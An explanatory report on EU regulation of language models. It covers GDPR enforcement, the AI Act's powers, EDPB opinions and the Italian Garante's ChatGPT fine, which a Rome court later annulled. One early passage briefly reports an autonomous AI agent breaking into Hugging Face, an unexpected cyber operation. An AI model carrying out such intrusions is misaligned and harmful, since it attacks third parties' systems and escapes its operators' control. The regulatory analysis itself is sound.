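# Why privacy regulators acted before security regulators in Europe's early oversight of language models

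## Privacy regulation, security regulation and who enforces them

A language model is a program that has learned the patterns of language from a very large body of text. It can write, summarise, translate, answer questions and produce code. The public became familiar with the technology in November 2022, when the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on one of its models. Within months, European authorities began taking formal steps against the companies behind such products. Most of those steps came from privacy regulators, while security regulators produced very little before August 2026.

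The EU's main law on AI is the AI Act, a 2024 regulation whose duties apply in stages. It covers large language models under the term "general-purpose AI model". The European Commission, the EU's executive, counts a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10²³ computing operations, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. The Act's definition of a provider includes anyone who develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under their own name, whether paid or free, as set out in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A language model provider, more narrowly, is a company such as OpenAI that develops a large language model and offers it, or a service built on it, to others. A bank that rents OpenAI's model to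 answer its customers' questions is not a language model provider.

An AI agent is a system in which a language model uses tools to act, such as by reading mail, running code or using websites, with little step-by-step human direction. A chatbot can draft an email for a person to send, whereas an agent can send it itself. In July 2026 an agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for AI developers. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) described this as the first reported case of an autonomous agent carrying out an unexpected cyber operation.

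### Privacy and four kinds of security

Privacy regulation governs the use of personal data, which is any information relating to an identifiable person. Most of the EU's privacy rules are in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. In the Stanford working paper *From Data Processing to Artificial Intelligence*, Zhou (2025) classes the GDPR as a fundamental rights law and the AI Act as a product safety law. Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal ground to use someone's data, and that person can ask to see the data or demand its correction or erasure. A product safety law focuses instead on the product and the seller's duties.

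Security is a looser word. In European law it covers at least four different jobs, and they fall to different authorities.

A company that holds personal data has to guard it against leaks, loss and tampering. A chatbot that showed one user another user's conversations would be an obvious failure. Zhou lists "integrity and confidentiality" among the GDPR's seven principles, so this kind of security is part of privacy law, and privacy regulators enforce it.

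Cybersecurity regulation protects networks and products by requiring organisations to keep intruders out of computers and software and to keep services running, whether or not personal data is involved. The two main EU laws are NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act. NIS2 is a directive that sets cybersecurity duties for organisations in listed sectors. The Cyber Resilience Act is a regulation on products with digital elements, and it applies in stages from 2026. The annexes to NIS2 list cloud computing and data centre companies alongside electricity suppliers, banks and hospitals, but have no entry for AI models.

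Much of a model's value lies in its weights, the numbers it learned in training, because anyone who copies them can run the model without the provider's safeguards. *Recital 115*, part of the AI Act's explanatory preamble, lists theft, accidental leakage, unauthorised release and the circumvention of safety measures among the dangers to guard against. The binding duty is in *Article 55*, which requires providers to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for general-purpose models with systemic risk and their physical infrastructure. These are the most capable models, which carry a risk of large-scale harm.

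One meaning of security is protecting others from the model. The European Commission's *Recital 110* page lists risks such as help with chemical or biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software vulnerabilities, models that copy themselves, and tool use that could interfere with critical infrastructure. Under Article 55 of the AI Act, providers of the most capable models have to test for such risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. Many people would call this safety and keep the word security for the other three meanings. The recital's list also includes "harming privacy", so the Act does not clearly separate security from privacy.

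The Hugging Face break-in falls under several of these headings. For Hugging Face it was a network security matter, and also a data protection matter if the agent reached personal data. For OpenAI the question was whether the company had done enough to protect others from its models. The security of the models themselves would have been at issue only if someone had stolen or tampered with them.

### The enforcers and their powers

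Six kinds of public body matter most for language model providers. The table lists the powers each had over companies on 2 August 2026.

| Body | What it oversees | Can it demand documents? | Can it stop a service? | Can it fine? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection authorities | Use of personal data | Yes | Yes, by banning the processing of data | Yes, up to 4% of worldwide turnover |
| European Data Protection Board (EDPB) | Consistency among data protection authorities | No | No | No, though it can bind an authority that does |
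| National cybersecurity agencies | Organisations in the sectors NIS2 lists | Yes | In part, by suspending a certification or authorisation | Yes, up to €10 million or 2% of turnover |
| ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | Advice and coordination | No | No | No |
| AI Office of the European Commission | General-purpose models, and most systems a provider builds on its own model | Yes | Yes, by requesting restriction, withdrawal or recall | Yes, up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
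| National market surveillance authorities | Most other AI systems | Yes | Yes, by restricting, prohibiting or withdrawing a system | Yes, up to 3% of turnover or €15 million for most breaches |

Every member state has a data protection authority, independent of its government. Italy's is the Garante and Ireland's is the Data Protection Commission (DPC). Article 58 of the *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) lets these authorities order a company to hand over any information they need, enter its premises, examine its equipment and impose "a temporary or definitive limitation including a ban on processing". The article contains no separate power to switch off a chatbot, but a ban on processing has much the same effect, because a company cannot run the service without processing its users' accounts and messages.

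The EDPB, which brings together the heads of these authorities, mostly issues guidance and opinions. Under the one-stop-shop rule, one lead authority normally handles a cross-border case, but the EDPB can issue a binding decision when other authorities disagree with the lead. Zhou recounts one such case, in which the Irish DPC at first accepted an argument from Facebook's owner, Meta, that its contract with users justified behavioural advertising. Other authorities objected, and the EDPB overruled the DPC, which then fined Meta €390 million.

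National cybersecurity agencies have strong formal powers over the organisations that NIS2 covers. They can inspect premises, order security audits and request information. The compliance guide *NIS2: Enforcement and Penalties* lists maximum fines of €10 million or 2% of global turnover for "essential" entities and €7 million or 1.4% for "important" ones. If an essential entity ignores a deadline, the authority can have its certification or authorisation suspended and can ask a court to temporarily bar its chief executive from managing it, under the provisions in Prighter's *Chapter 7 (Art. 31 — 37)*. Suspending a certificate is a weaker sanction than banning data processing, because it only affects a company that needs the certificate to operate. ENISA has none of these powers and acts as an adviser and coordinator.

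The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose models. Soares put its staff at 145 in late July 2026, including 38 in the AI safety team. *Article 88* of the AI Act gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules on these models. Its strongest power is mildly worded, since under *Article 93* the Commission "may request" a provider to withdraw a model, whereas a data protection authority can impose an outright ban. The gap is probably smaller than it looks because the power to fine backs such requests, as Christoph (2026) points out in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

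Market surveillance authorities are the national bodies that check whether products on sale meet EU rules, and the AI Act adds AI systems to their work. Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 removed much of their responsibility for language model providers. Under the amended Article 75, the AI Office alone supervises a system when the same company or group developed both the system and its underlying model, as with ChatGPT. Exceptions include systems used in critical infrastructure or the administration of justice. If a national authority is investigating a high-risk system built on another company's model and cannot get the information it needs about that model, it has to ask the AI Office, which has 30 days to supply what it considers relevant.

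Privacy regulators kept their authority under the AI Act. Article 2 of the Act, as amended, leaves the GDPR in place apart from a few provisions. The same company can therefore answer to the AI Office for its model and to a data protection authority for the personal data it uses.

### The claim, the period and the meaning of "dominated"

The claim at issue is that privacy regulators dominated the early oversight of language models in Europe. "Early" means from November 2022 to 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

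The laws took effect at different times. When ChatGPT appeared, the GDPR had applied for four and a half years. Member states did not have to apply NIS2 until 18 October 2024. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, its first prohibitions applied from February 2025, and its duties for providers of general-purpose models followed in August 2025. For the last year of the period, providers had duties under the AI Act, but the AI Office could only engage with them informally.

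If security authorities were inactive during the period mainly because they lacked powers, they should have acted soon after gaining them. The first sign suggests that they did. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, though this doesn't show whether it went beyond asking for information.

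"Dominated" can refer to the number of formal actions (such as investigations, orders and fines), the sanctions that courts have not annulled, or the changes companies made to their products because a regulator intervened.

These measures can give different results, as they did under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Christoph recalls that its duties for the largest platforms began to apply in August 2023 and that the Commission soon opened proceedings against X, and later against TikTok, AliExpress, Meta and others. The Commission had been busy, but none of these early cases produced a fine in the first year. It may still have done rather well in its effect on companies. Christoph thinks platforms that might have treated the law as a formality took it more seriously once they saw the Commission enforcing it.

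A count of formal actions also misses informal supervision. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office has held "technical compliance dialogues" since August 2025 to improve how providers assess and reduce systemic risks. The Commission calls these dialogues its "first tool of choice". It names no company and no product that changed as a result, so it is difficult to know how much weight to give them.

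Some action came from outside both privacy and security regulation. Manipulated sexually explicit images spread on X around the start of 2026, and that January the Commission began formally investigating the company and its AI tool Grok, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) recounts. The Commission relied on the Digital Services Act, and the case concerned harmful content on a platform. It counts against the stronger claim that only privacy regulators acted.

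This report focuses on the EU and uses the United Kingdom as a comparison. The UK stopped following new EU legislation at the end of 2020, so the later AI Act did not become part of British law. It kept its own version of the GDPR, which its Information Commissioner's Office enforces. British authorities therefore dealt with many of the same companies under a similar privacy law, but without an AI Office.

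## How data protection law reaches a language model provider

The GDPR applies to companies that make language models because those companies handle information about people. It contains no rules written for language models, so regulators take a case from a complaint to an order under the same provisions they would use for a bank or a dating app.

### From a model's launch to a regulator's order

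A provider starts by collecting text, much of it through web scraping, the automated copying of public websites. News stories, forum threads and personal pages are full of details about real people, and the legal article *Generative AI and data protection* describes language models as scraping nearly the whole internet. Users add more personal data after launch, such as when a manager pastes a colleague's sick note into the chat or somebody asks for advice about a divorce. The answers can also contain personal data, even when they are false. If a chatbot invents a criminal record for a living person, it has still produced information relating to that person.

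Most GDPR duties fall on the "controller", meaning whoever decides why and how to use personal data. A company that chooses its own training data and runs its own chatbot fits that description. The EDPB's *Report of the work undertaken by the ChatGPT Taskforce* (2024) names OpenAI as the controller under investigation. Authorities have more difficulty assigning responsibility when a bank builds a customer service tool on another company's model, because the bank then makes some of the decisions.

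Under Article 3(2), the GDPR applies to a company with no establishment in the EU if it offers goods or services, even free ones, to people there or monitors their behaviour there. A Californian company that offers a chatbot to users in Italy is therefore covered. The provision is harder to apply to text that a company scraped before it had any European users, because the use of the data has to relate to the offer or the monitoring. But a provider that later sells the resulting model in Europe would struggle to deny the link.

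Anyone who thinks a company has misused their data can complain to an authority under Article 77, in the country where they live, where they work or where the alleged misuse took place. Under Article 80, they can have a non-profit organisation that works on data protection complain for them. Member states may also allow such organisations to complain without a mandate from anyone affected. Authorities can also open cases without a complaint.

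Article 58 gives data protection authorities their investigative powers. The authorities investigating ChatGPT relied on two of them, the power to demand information and the power to carry out data protection audits. The Irish law firm Philip Lee cites the very detailed five-page questionnaire annexed to the taskforce's report as a guide to what a provider can expect. If an authority finds a breach, it can limit or ban processing without first imposing a fine. It can also reprimand the provider, or order it to change its practices or erase data. The provider can challenge the decision in a national court.

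How fast an authority can act depends partly on where the company is based. OpenAI had no establishment in the EU until 15 February 2024, so the one-stop-shop did not apply and each national authority could proceed alone, as the law firm William Fry explains in *AI, ChatGPT and the EDPB*. Italy issued its 2023 order against ChatGPT before then. The Irish DPC has since become the lead authority. Under Article 66, another authority can still impose provisional measures on its own territory for up to three months if it sees an urgent need to protect people's rights. It must send its reasons to the other authorities concerned, the EDPB and the Commission. If it wants final measures, it can ask the EDPB for an urgent opinion or binding decision.

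Article 83 sets two ceilings for fines. The upper ceiling is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a provider with €10 billion in turnover could be fined up to €400 million. It applies to breaches of the basic principles, processing without a legal ground, violations of people's rights and defiance of an authority's order. The lower ceiling is half as high and applies to breaches of many organisational duties, including the specific security duties in Articles 32 to 34.

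None of these steps requires a law about AI. An authority needs to establish that the company uses personal data and falls within the GDPR's reach. It does not have to classify the model, wait for a standards body to define good practice, or show that anyone broke into a system or came to harm. Under the accountability principle in Article 5(2), the company then has to demonstrate that it complies. A provider that cannot name a valid legal ground for its training data is in breach even if its model is secure.

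### The five stages in the taskforce's report

The EDPB set up its ChatGPT taskforce in 2023 so that national authorities could exchange information about their inquiries, coordinate what they told the public and identify questions that needed a common answer. It published interim views on 23 May 2024 but did not rule on whether OpenAI had broken the law.

The taskforce divided OpenAI's use of data into five stages: collecting training data, preparing and filtering it, training the model, handling prompts and outputs, and training the model on users' prompts. Each use of personal data needs one of the legal grounds in Article 6, and this division lets an authority object to one stage without objecting to the others.

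To justify using scraped training data, OpenAI relied on "legitimate interests", a legal ground that allows a company to use personal data without consent if its reasons outweigh the effect on the people concerned. Asking everyone who appears on the web for consent would hardly have been workable. The taskforce did not rule out this ground for OpenAI. But it said providers should have measures in place to delete or anonymise scraped personal data before training, according to the passages quoted in Global Relay's *EU taskforce reports on tackling ChatGPT privacy challenges*.

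Sensitive data, such as information about someone's health, religion or politics, also needs an exception under Article 9. One exception covers data that a person has "manifestly made public". Philip Lee reports that the taskforce read this narrowly. The person must have intended to publish the information and taken a clear step to do so, so it is not enough that a page is open to everyone. A friend's post about someone's illness would not qualify. The taskforce also accepted that a company could hardly check scraped material case by case. Automated filtering is one possible safeguard, but a filter will miss some sensitive data, and the taskforce did not say how much a provider could miss and still comply.

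The provider must tell users clearly that it may train on what they type. It also cannot shift its own risks to them, and 5 Essex Chambers' *The Data Brief* gives terms and conditions as an example of how a company might try. The taskforce assumed that people will sooner or later enter personal data, so OpenAI could not defend itself by saying that its rules prohibited this.

Accuracy was a harder issue, because the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and a language model produces likely text rather than checked facts. OpenAI warned users that answers could be wrong. The taskforce thought such warnings helpful but "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle", as quoted in Silicon Republic's *ChatGPT still not meeting EU data accuracy standards, says EDPB* (2024). The right to correction raised a related problem. Global Relay notes that when OpenAI could not technically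 correct a false statement about someone, it suggested that the person ask for erasure instead.

Lawyers and journalists read the report differently. Philip Lee found it "perhaps more accepting than many were expecting" and noted that Meta, Anthropic and the French company Mistral also relied on legitimate interests. Global Relay stressed how much remained unresolved a year after the taskforce began work. Both readings are fair, because the authorities had declined to rule out legitimate interests, the industry's preferred legal ground, but had not said what a provider must do to satisfy it.

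### Whether a trained model contains personal data

Training a language model produces a file of weights. If that file contains personal data, the GDPR applies to storing it, copying it to a customer and running it, and people may be able to demand that the provider erase their data from the model. If it does not, the GDPR covers only the training and the model's later inputs and outputs.

The data protection authority of the German city-state of Hamburg argued in its discussion paper of 15 July 2024, *Large Language Models and Personal Data*, that merely storing a language model is not processing under the GDPR, because the model holds no personal data (thesis reproduced in poklaszlo, *Do large language models store personal data?*, 2024). It reasoned that a trained model lacks a "direct, targeted association to individuals" (quoted in Bloomberg Tax, *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens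 Split in US, EU Approach*, 2024). Hamburg accepted that a chatbot can output personal data. People could still use their rights over the inputs and outputs of the finished system (Digital Policy Alert, summary of the paper).

The Swiss law firm VISCHER (2024) replied two days later. When asked who runs the Swiss data protection authority, ChatGPT gives a name that was not in the question. VISCHER treats the prompt as the means of access to that information. On this view, whether a model contains personal data depends on whether anyone is reasonably likely to use such a prompt, and the answer can differ from one application to the next.

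The disagreement is over whether information has to be stored in the model as a recognisable record, or whether it is enough that someone can extract it. By September 2024 the Irish DPC had asked the EDPB to decide, telling it that the national authorities had no common position. The EDPB answered on 17 December 2024 in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects*.

The EDPB rejected Hamburg's general rule. Personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, it wrote, and encoded information can still relate to a person even if nobody could recognise it by looking at the numbers. It cited research in which people had extracted training data from models, including ones in commercial use. But it did not conclude that every model contains personal data. A model counts as anonymous if two likelihoods are both insignificant for any individual whose data went into it:

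- that someone could extract personal data about them directly from the model;
- that someone could obtain such data through queries, deliberately or by accident.

The test covers all the means that the provider or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, time and available technology. A model on the open web therefore faces a stricter examination than one that only a company's employees can reach. Some models fail because of what they are designed to do, and the EDPB gives the example of a model fine-tuned to imitate a particular person's voice.

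This standard is hard for a large model to meet because it refers to "any individual", so one person whose phone number the model has memorised could be enough to defeat the claim of anonymity. The provider has to produce the technical evidence. It can show that it filtered its data, used training methods that limit memorisation and tested the model against known attacks, but passing those tests only proves resistance to those attacks. If the documentation does not convince the authority that the anonymisation measures were effective, the authority can find a breach of the accountability principle without extracting any data itself.

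An EDPB opinion guides the authorities but does not bind the courts, and two later court rulings bear on the dispute. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held in *EDPS v SRB* that data with the names replaced by codes is not personal data for everyone in all cases, because much depends on whether the holder can identify the people behind it. This fits VISCHER's approach better than it fits a fixed yes or no. In November 2025 a Munich court found, in a copyright case against OpenAI, that a model contained copies of song lyrics it had memorised, because simple prompts could reproduce them. That reasoning is hard to reconcile with Hamburg's paper, but it comes from a first-instance judgment under a different law. Neither ruling decides when a model's weights are personal data.

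### The test for legitimate interests

A provider can still train on personal data if it has a legal ground, and the EDPB devoted much of the opinion to one such ground, legitimate interests. To rely on it, the provider has to pass all three parts of the legitimate interests test.

The provider first needs an interest that is lawful, clearly stated and real rather than speculative. This requirement is easy to meet, and the EDPB's examples include developing a chatbot to assist users and improving threat detection in a computer system.

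The use of personal data must also be necessary. If the company could reach the same goal with a model that involved no personal data, it must do so. Otherwise, the authority considers how much personal data the company uses and whether a less intrusive method would work as well. One such method might be to replace real names and email addresses with invented ones, since a model can usually learn how people argue from forum posts without data on who wrote them.

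The last part weighs the company's interest against those of the people whose data it uses. The outcome depends heavily on what those people could reasonably expect. Someone who posted on a public forum years ago may not know that the post is still online, let alone that a company might train a model on it, and a line in a privacy policy is not enough to show that they expected this. The assessment also considers the source and sensitivity of the data, the scale of collection and whether any of the people are children.

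If this balance seems to weigh against a provider, the provider can add safeguards. It might respect the settings websites use to opt out of scraping, or wait between collecting data and using it so that people have time to object. It could also offer an unconditional opt-out or filter personal data out of the model's answers. Measures that the GDPR already requires do not count as added safeguards.

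The balancing exercise also lets privacy authorities consider some dangers that have little to do with privacy in the ordinary sense. The EDPB includes risks to a person's safety from malicious use of a model, and suggests that authorities check for controls against deepfakes, phishing, fraud and manipulative AI agents. A data protection authority can therefore ask a provider what it does to prevent misuse, but only as part of judging whether the use of personal data is lawful. This gives the authority much less scope than a general duty to make models safe would.

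The EDPB did not analyse sensitive data in the opinion, which leaves a large gap. It did cite a 2023 Court of Justice judgment in a case involving Meta. Under that judgment, if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data in bulk and cannot separate them at the time, the ban on processing sensitive data covers the whole set when it contains a single sensitive item and no exception applies. Read literally, the judgment would extend the ban to almost any large scrape of the web, whatever the outcome of the balancing test.

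### When the training was unlawful

An authority that finds unlawful training can fine the provider, temporarily limit its use of data, or order it to erase the unlawfully used part of the dataset. If that is impossible, the authority can order the provider to erase the whole dataset or the model itself, provided the measure is proportionate. The EDPB tells authorities to consider the gravity of the breach, the risks to people, the cost and feasibility of the remedy, and whether retraining would fix the problem. Deleting a model would destroy an enormous investment, so the threat of deletion gives an authority leverage even if no order follows.

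What happens to later uses of the model depends on who runs it and whether personal data remains inside.

| Situation | What follows for later use |
|---|---|
| The developer runs the model, and personal data remains inside | An order to delete the data also stops its later use. If the developer relies on legitimate interests to run the model, the unlawful training can count against it. |
| Another company runs the model, and personal data remains inside | That company should have checked where the data came from and whether an authority or court had already found a breach. How thorough the check must be depends on the risks. |
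| The developer made the model anonymous before anyone put it to use | The GDPR does not apply to running the model if this involves no personal data. It does apply to any personal data that users then type in. |

Providers have a strong reason to argue that their models are anonymous because, as the last row shows, an anonymous model can stay in use even if the authority punishes the original training. The EDPB warns that merely asserting anonymity is not enough. The middle row matters to banks, hospitals and other customers. An adverse decision against a provider creates a problem for them too, because they can hardly claim not to know about a published finding.

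### The Digital Omnibus proposals on AI training

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to settle part of this by legislation, through a package of amendments to EU digital law called the Digital Omnibus. The part on the AI Act has been in force since July 2026, but the part on the GDPR remains a proposal. A new Article 88c would state that companies can rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI. Article 9(2)(k) would add an exception for sensitive data that turns up incidentally in AI training. The Commission also wanted to narrow the definition of personal data to exclude coded data for any company that cannot re-identify the people concerned.

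Supporters of the EU's Digital Omnibus saw a chance to restrain the privacy authorities as well as help developers. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) recommended both AI provisions. It also criticized member states for dropping a clause that would have let a body other than the EDPB interpret what counts as personal data.

The member states, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, changed their minds about Article 88c. A draft of 15 April 2026 explicitly opposed it, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. This was a harder line than that of the EDPB, which in February had joined the EU institutions' data protection supervisor in supporting the idea on condition that lawmakers added safeguards. The negotiating position the Council agreed on 21 October, announced in its press release *Digital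 rulebook* (2026), restored the provision as Article 88bis.

The Council's version lets companies use personal data to develop and run AI on the basis of legitimate interests, without asking for consent. Cornelißen (2026) writes in *Daten-Omnibus* that the balancing test remains because it is part of that legal ground, and that people keep their right to object. Sensitive data may be present only incidentally. A company that finds any must delete it or, where this is technically impossible, keep it out of the model's answers and away from third parties. The Council did not change the definition of personal data, but it added rules on coded data and wants the EDPB to explain how they work in practice. Privacy authorities would therefore keep a large say over what counts as personal data, which determines how far their powers extend.

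The Austrian campaign group noyb, whose complaints have led to many GDPR cases, disagrees with the Council's reading. In its October 2026 statement, noyb calls the change a "digital expropriation" and argues that it would automatically treat a company's interest in AI as overriding people's rights. It also argues that the safeguards the Council mentions add nothing because they would apply anyway. The group is right that references to existing duties create no new protection. Its claim that the balance would always favour the company is harder to reconcile with the text, which still relies on the balancing test in Article 6(1)(f). The effect would depend largely on how courts read the new article alongside Article 6(1)(f). The least disruptive reading would confirm what the EDPB already accepts, that developing AI can be a legitimate interest, and leave the rest of the test in place.

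Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position. Noyb lists Germany among the supporters of the AI provision. Both may be true, since the German objections in press reports concerned trade secrets and cookie rules. The European Parliament expects to agree its own position in February 2027, and negotiations between the institutions can only start after that. Ströbele Romero (2026) reports in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that Parliament's political camps were still far apart in early October. In December 2026 providers therefore still had to justify their training under the existing GDPR. If Article 88bis becomes law, it would mainly weaken the argument that a provider had no legal ground for training. An authority could still pursue a company that failed to inform people,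 ignored their objections or produced false statements about them.

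## The Italian case against ChatGPT

Italy's Garante is the only authority to have pursued a case over ChatGPT's launch from an urgent order through to a fine. The case began with a software fault in March 2023. Three years later a court in Rome annulled the fine without deciding whether OpenAI had broken the law.

### The leak and the order of 30 March 2023

For nine hours on 20 March 2023, some ChatGPT users could see the titles of other people's conversations in their own chat history. The fault also exposed some subscribers' names, email addresses and partial card details. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision that imposed the fine, traces the leak to coding errors that sent some users' traffic to other users. Nobody had attacked the system. The fault affected 1.2% of the paying subscribers who were active during those hours, and OpenAI counted 440 people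 in Italy whose data might have been exposed. OpenAI fixed the fault the same day.

A company normally has 72 hours to report such a breach to the competent data protection authority. OpenAI met the deadline but reported only to the Irish DPC. It was about to set up an Irish subsidiary, incorporated on 24 March, and said it had assumed the DPC would pass the report on. The Garante learned of the leak from the press.

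The leak drew the Garante's attention to ChatGPT, and the regulator opened an inquiry on its own initiative. On 30 March its president issued an urgent order that temporarily stopped OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy. According to the order, OpenAI had not properly told people how it used their data and had no legal ground for training on it. ChatGPT also made false statements about people, and OpenAI did not check users' ages although its own terms set a minimum of 13. None of these problems depended on the leak, but the GDPR allowed the Garante to examine them too. OpenAI responded by withdrawing the service from Italy.

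### The April conditions and the return of the service

On 11 April the Garante agreed to suspend the order if OpenAI met nine conditions. It set a deadline of 30 April for the first seven and later dates for the age verification plan and the information campaign.

| What the Garante required | What OpenAI reported |
|---|---|
| A public notice explaining to users and non-users how OpenAI trains its models | A new notice in its privacy policy and help centre |
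| A link to the notice that people see before they register | Links on the home, login and registration pages |
| A way for anyone, including non-users, to object to training on their data | An online form for people in Europe |
| A way to correct false statements about a person, or to erase the data if correction is impossible | Further research on correction, with requests by email or the same form in the meantime |
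| Consent or legitimate interests, instead of a contract, as the legal ground for training on users' data | Legitimate interests |
| A way for users to object to training on their chats | An opt-out form |
| An age gate that relies on the age users state | A bar on under-13s, and confirmation of parental consent from those aged 13 to 17 |
| A plan for real age verification, to take effect by 30 September | Checks by an outside company, Yoti |
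| An information campaign in the Italian media, with content agreed in advance | A newspaper interview, advertisements in two newspapers, a web page and a planned video |

ChatGPT returned to Italy at the end of April. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* gives the date as 11 April, but that was when the Garante set its conditions. The age gate had to be ready when the service came back, and OpenAI did not report that it had met the first seven conditions until 28 April. The later date also fits Dataconomy's *Italy slaps OpenAI with a €15M fine over GDPR breach in ChatGPT* (2024), which quotes an OpenAI spokesperson saying the company worked with the Garante to restore the service "a month later".

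Theodore Christakis, a law professor at the University of Grenoble Alpes, thinks the order achieved a good deal. In the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), he argues that OpenAI changed its product because a regulator forced it to, long before any fine. His argument fits some changes better than others. Users had been able to opt out of training on their chats since the launch, first by contacting OpenAI's support staff and, from February 2023, through an online form. People who had never used ChatGPT had no such option until the Garante intervened, as OpenAI confirmed at a hearing in April 2024.

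People across Europe could use the objection form, but OpenAI introduced the Yoti age checks only for users in Italy. Those users could prove their age with an identity document, a small card transaction or a selfie that Yoti's software used to estimate their age.

OpenAI began the information campaign without first agreeing its content with the Garante. Its chief technology officer gave an interview to the newspaper *La Repubblica*, and the company bought space in that paper and *La Stampa*. The Garante objected strongly. OpenAI then offered to arrange television and radio messages, which the Garante judged unlikely to reach enough people. OpenAI later said that it had misunderstood the order and had no marketing department at the time.

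### The charges and the €15 million fine

The Garante sent OpenAI formal charges on 26 January 2024. It adopted its decision on 2 November and announced it on 20 December. By then the charges covered much more than the leak, and the Garante did not uphold all of them.

| GDPR article | Alleged infringement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 33 | Failure to report the leak to the Garante | Fine of €320,000 |
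| 5(2) and 6 | No proof that OpenAI had chosen a legal ground for training before the launch | Part of a joint fine of €9 million |
| 5(1)(a), 12 and 13 | Missing or unclear information about the use of personal data | Part of the same €9 million |
| 24 and 25(1) | No age checks at registration | Part of the same €9 million |
| 83(5)(e) | Failure to run the information campaign as ordered | Fine of €5.68 million |
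| 8 | Breach of the rules on children's consent | No infringement, because OpenAI provided the service under a contract and did not rely on consent |
| 5(1)(d) | False statements about people | Transfer to the Irish DPC |

OpenAI's failure to report the leak to the Garante accounted for about 2% of the total fine. The Garante considered this a minor infringement because the leak exposed few people and OpenAI had fixed it quickly and told an authority, though the wrong one. The fine for the flawed information campaign was almost eighteen times as large.

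The Garante did not find that OpenAI had protected its users' data poorly. A security incident had opened the case, but the only charge that arose from it was under Article 33, which covers reporting. The formal order at the end of the decision also lists Article 32, which requires companies to keep personal data secure, but this is probably a slip, because the findings and the calculation of the fine refer only to Article 33.

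The Garante found that OpenAI could not prove it had chosen any legal ground for training ChatGPT by 30 November 2022, when it launched the service. It did not decide whether legitimate interests could justify the training. The company's first draft assessment dated from 24 February 2023. OpenAI replied that it had released ChatGPT as a research preview, and that the GDPR began to apply only once people in the EU had discovered it and used it as a service. The Garante rejected this because whether the GDPR applies depends on what a company offers, and OpenAI had offered ChatGPT worldwide from the first day.

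On transparency, OpenAI pointed to more than 170 posts, research papers and other publications about its work since 2016. The Garante saw no reason why an ordinary person would have looked for them, especially someone who had never used ChatGPT. The privacy policy in force in March 2023 was available only in English. It referred to improving the company's services, which gave readers little information about training a language model, and it contained no information for non-users.

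The lack of age checks was easier to establish. OpenAI's terms required users under 18 to have a parent's permission, but they could register without showing that they had it. ChatGPT had 1.8 million monthly users in Italy by March 2023. OpenAI argued that neither Italian law nor the GDPR required age verification. The Garante answered that a company relying on a contract with its users must be able to show that the contract is valid.

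The €15 million total was 1.58% of OpenAI's 2023 worldwide turnover of about €948 million. The Garante also ordered a new information campaign, this time lasting six months. Christakis questioned whether the amount was proportionate, given the €20 million fine on the facial recognition company Clearview AI for what many saw as mass surveillance. He still thought the findings were "difficult to contest on the merits". OpenAI could have closed the case by paying half the fine within sixty days, but it went to court.

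### Why the court annulled the decision

OpenAI asked the Court of Rome to annul the decision on ten grounds. Filing the challenge automatically suspended the order to run a new campaign until the case was decided. On 21 March 2025 the court also suspended the fine, on condition that OpenAI provided a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026 the court annulled the whole decision. Its judgment (Tribunale di Roma, 2026) deals only with the first ground, that the Garante no longer had the power to decide the case.

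That power depends on two articles of the GDPR. Under Article 55, the general rule, each authority acts on its own country's territory. Article 56 makes an exception for cross-border cases, known as the one-stop-shop, in which the authority of the country where the company has its only or main EU establishment takes the lead. The lead authority sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which can object.

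Even under this exception, another authority can handle a case that affects people only in its own country, take urgent provisional measures, or act if the lead authority declines the case. The court found that none of these grounds applied to the fine.

The general rule applied at first because OpenAI launched ChatGPT without an EU establishment. On 15 February 2024, less than three weeks after the Garante had sent its charges, the Irish DPC formally recognised OpenAI Ireland as the company's sole EU establishment. The GDPR has no rule for a case already under way when this happens, so the court turned to the EDPB's *Opinion 8/2019 on the competence of a supervisory authority* (2019), which it treated as authoritative guidance although it is not binding law.

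The EDPB had concluded that the lead role can move to another authority at any time before a final decision. If a company creates its first EU establishment during a case, "every pending proceeding" passes to the authority in that country. The court accepted that the Garante had lawfully opened its proceedings in January 2024. But the Garante had not reached a final decision by 15 February, so it should have sent the case to Ireland.

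The Garante argued that this rule covered only infringements that were still going on. OpenAI's deadline for reporting the leak, for example, had passed on 23 March 2023, and events in Ireland a year later could not change that. The Garante therefore kept the infringements it regarded as complete. It sent the DPC the charge about false statements, which it regarded as continuing, and the question of whether legitimate interests could justify OpenAI's training.

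Much of the dispute was over the word "mainly". The EDPB had written that the questions before it "mainly relate to infringements of a continuing or continuous nature", and the Garante read this as limiting the whole opinion to such infringements. The court replied that "mainly" does not mean "only", and that the EDPB was merely describing the cases in which a change of establishment was most likely to matter.

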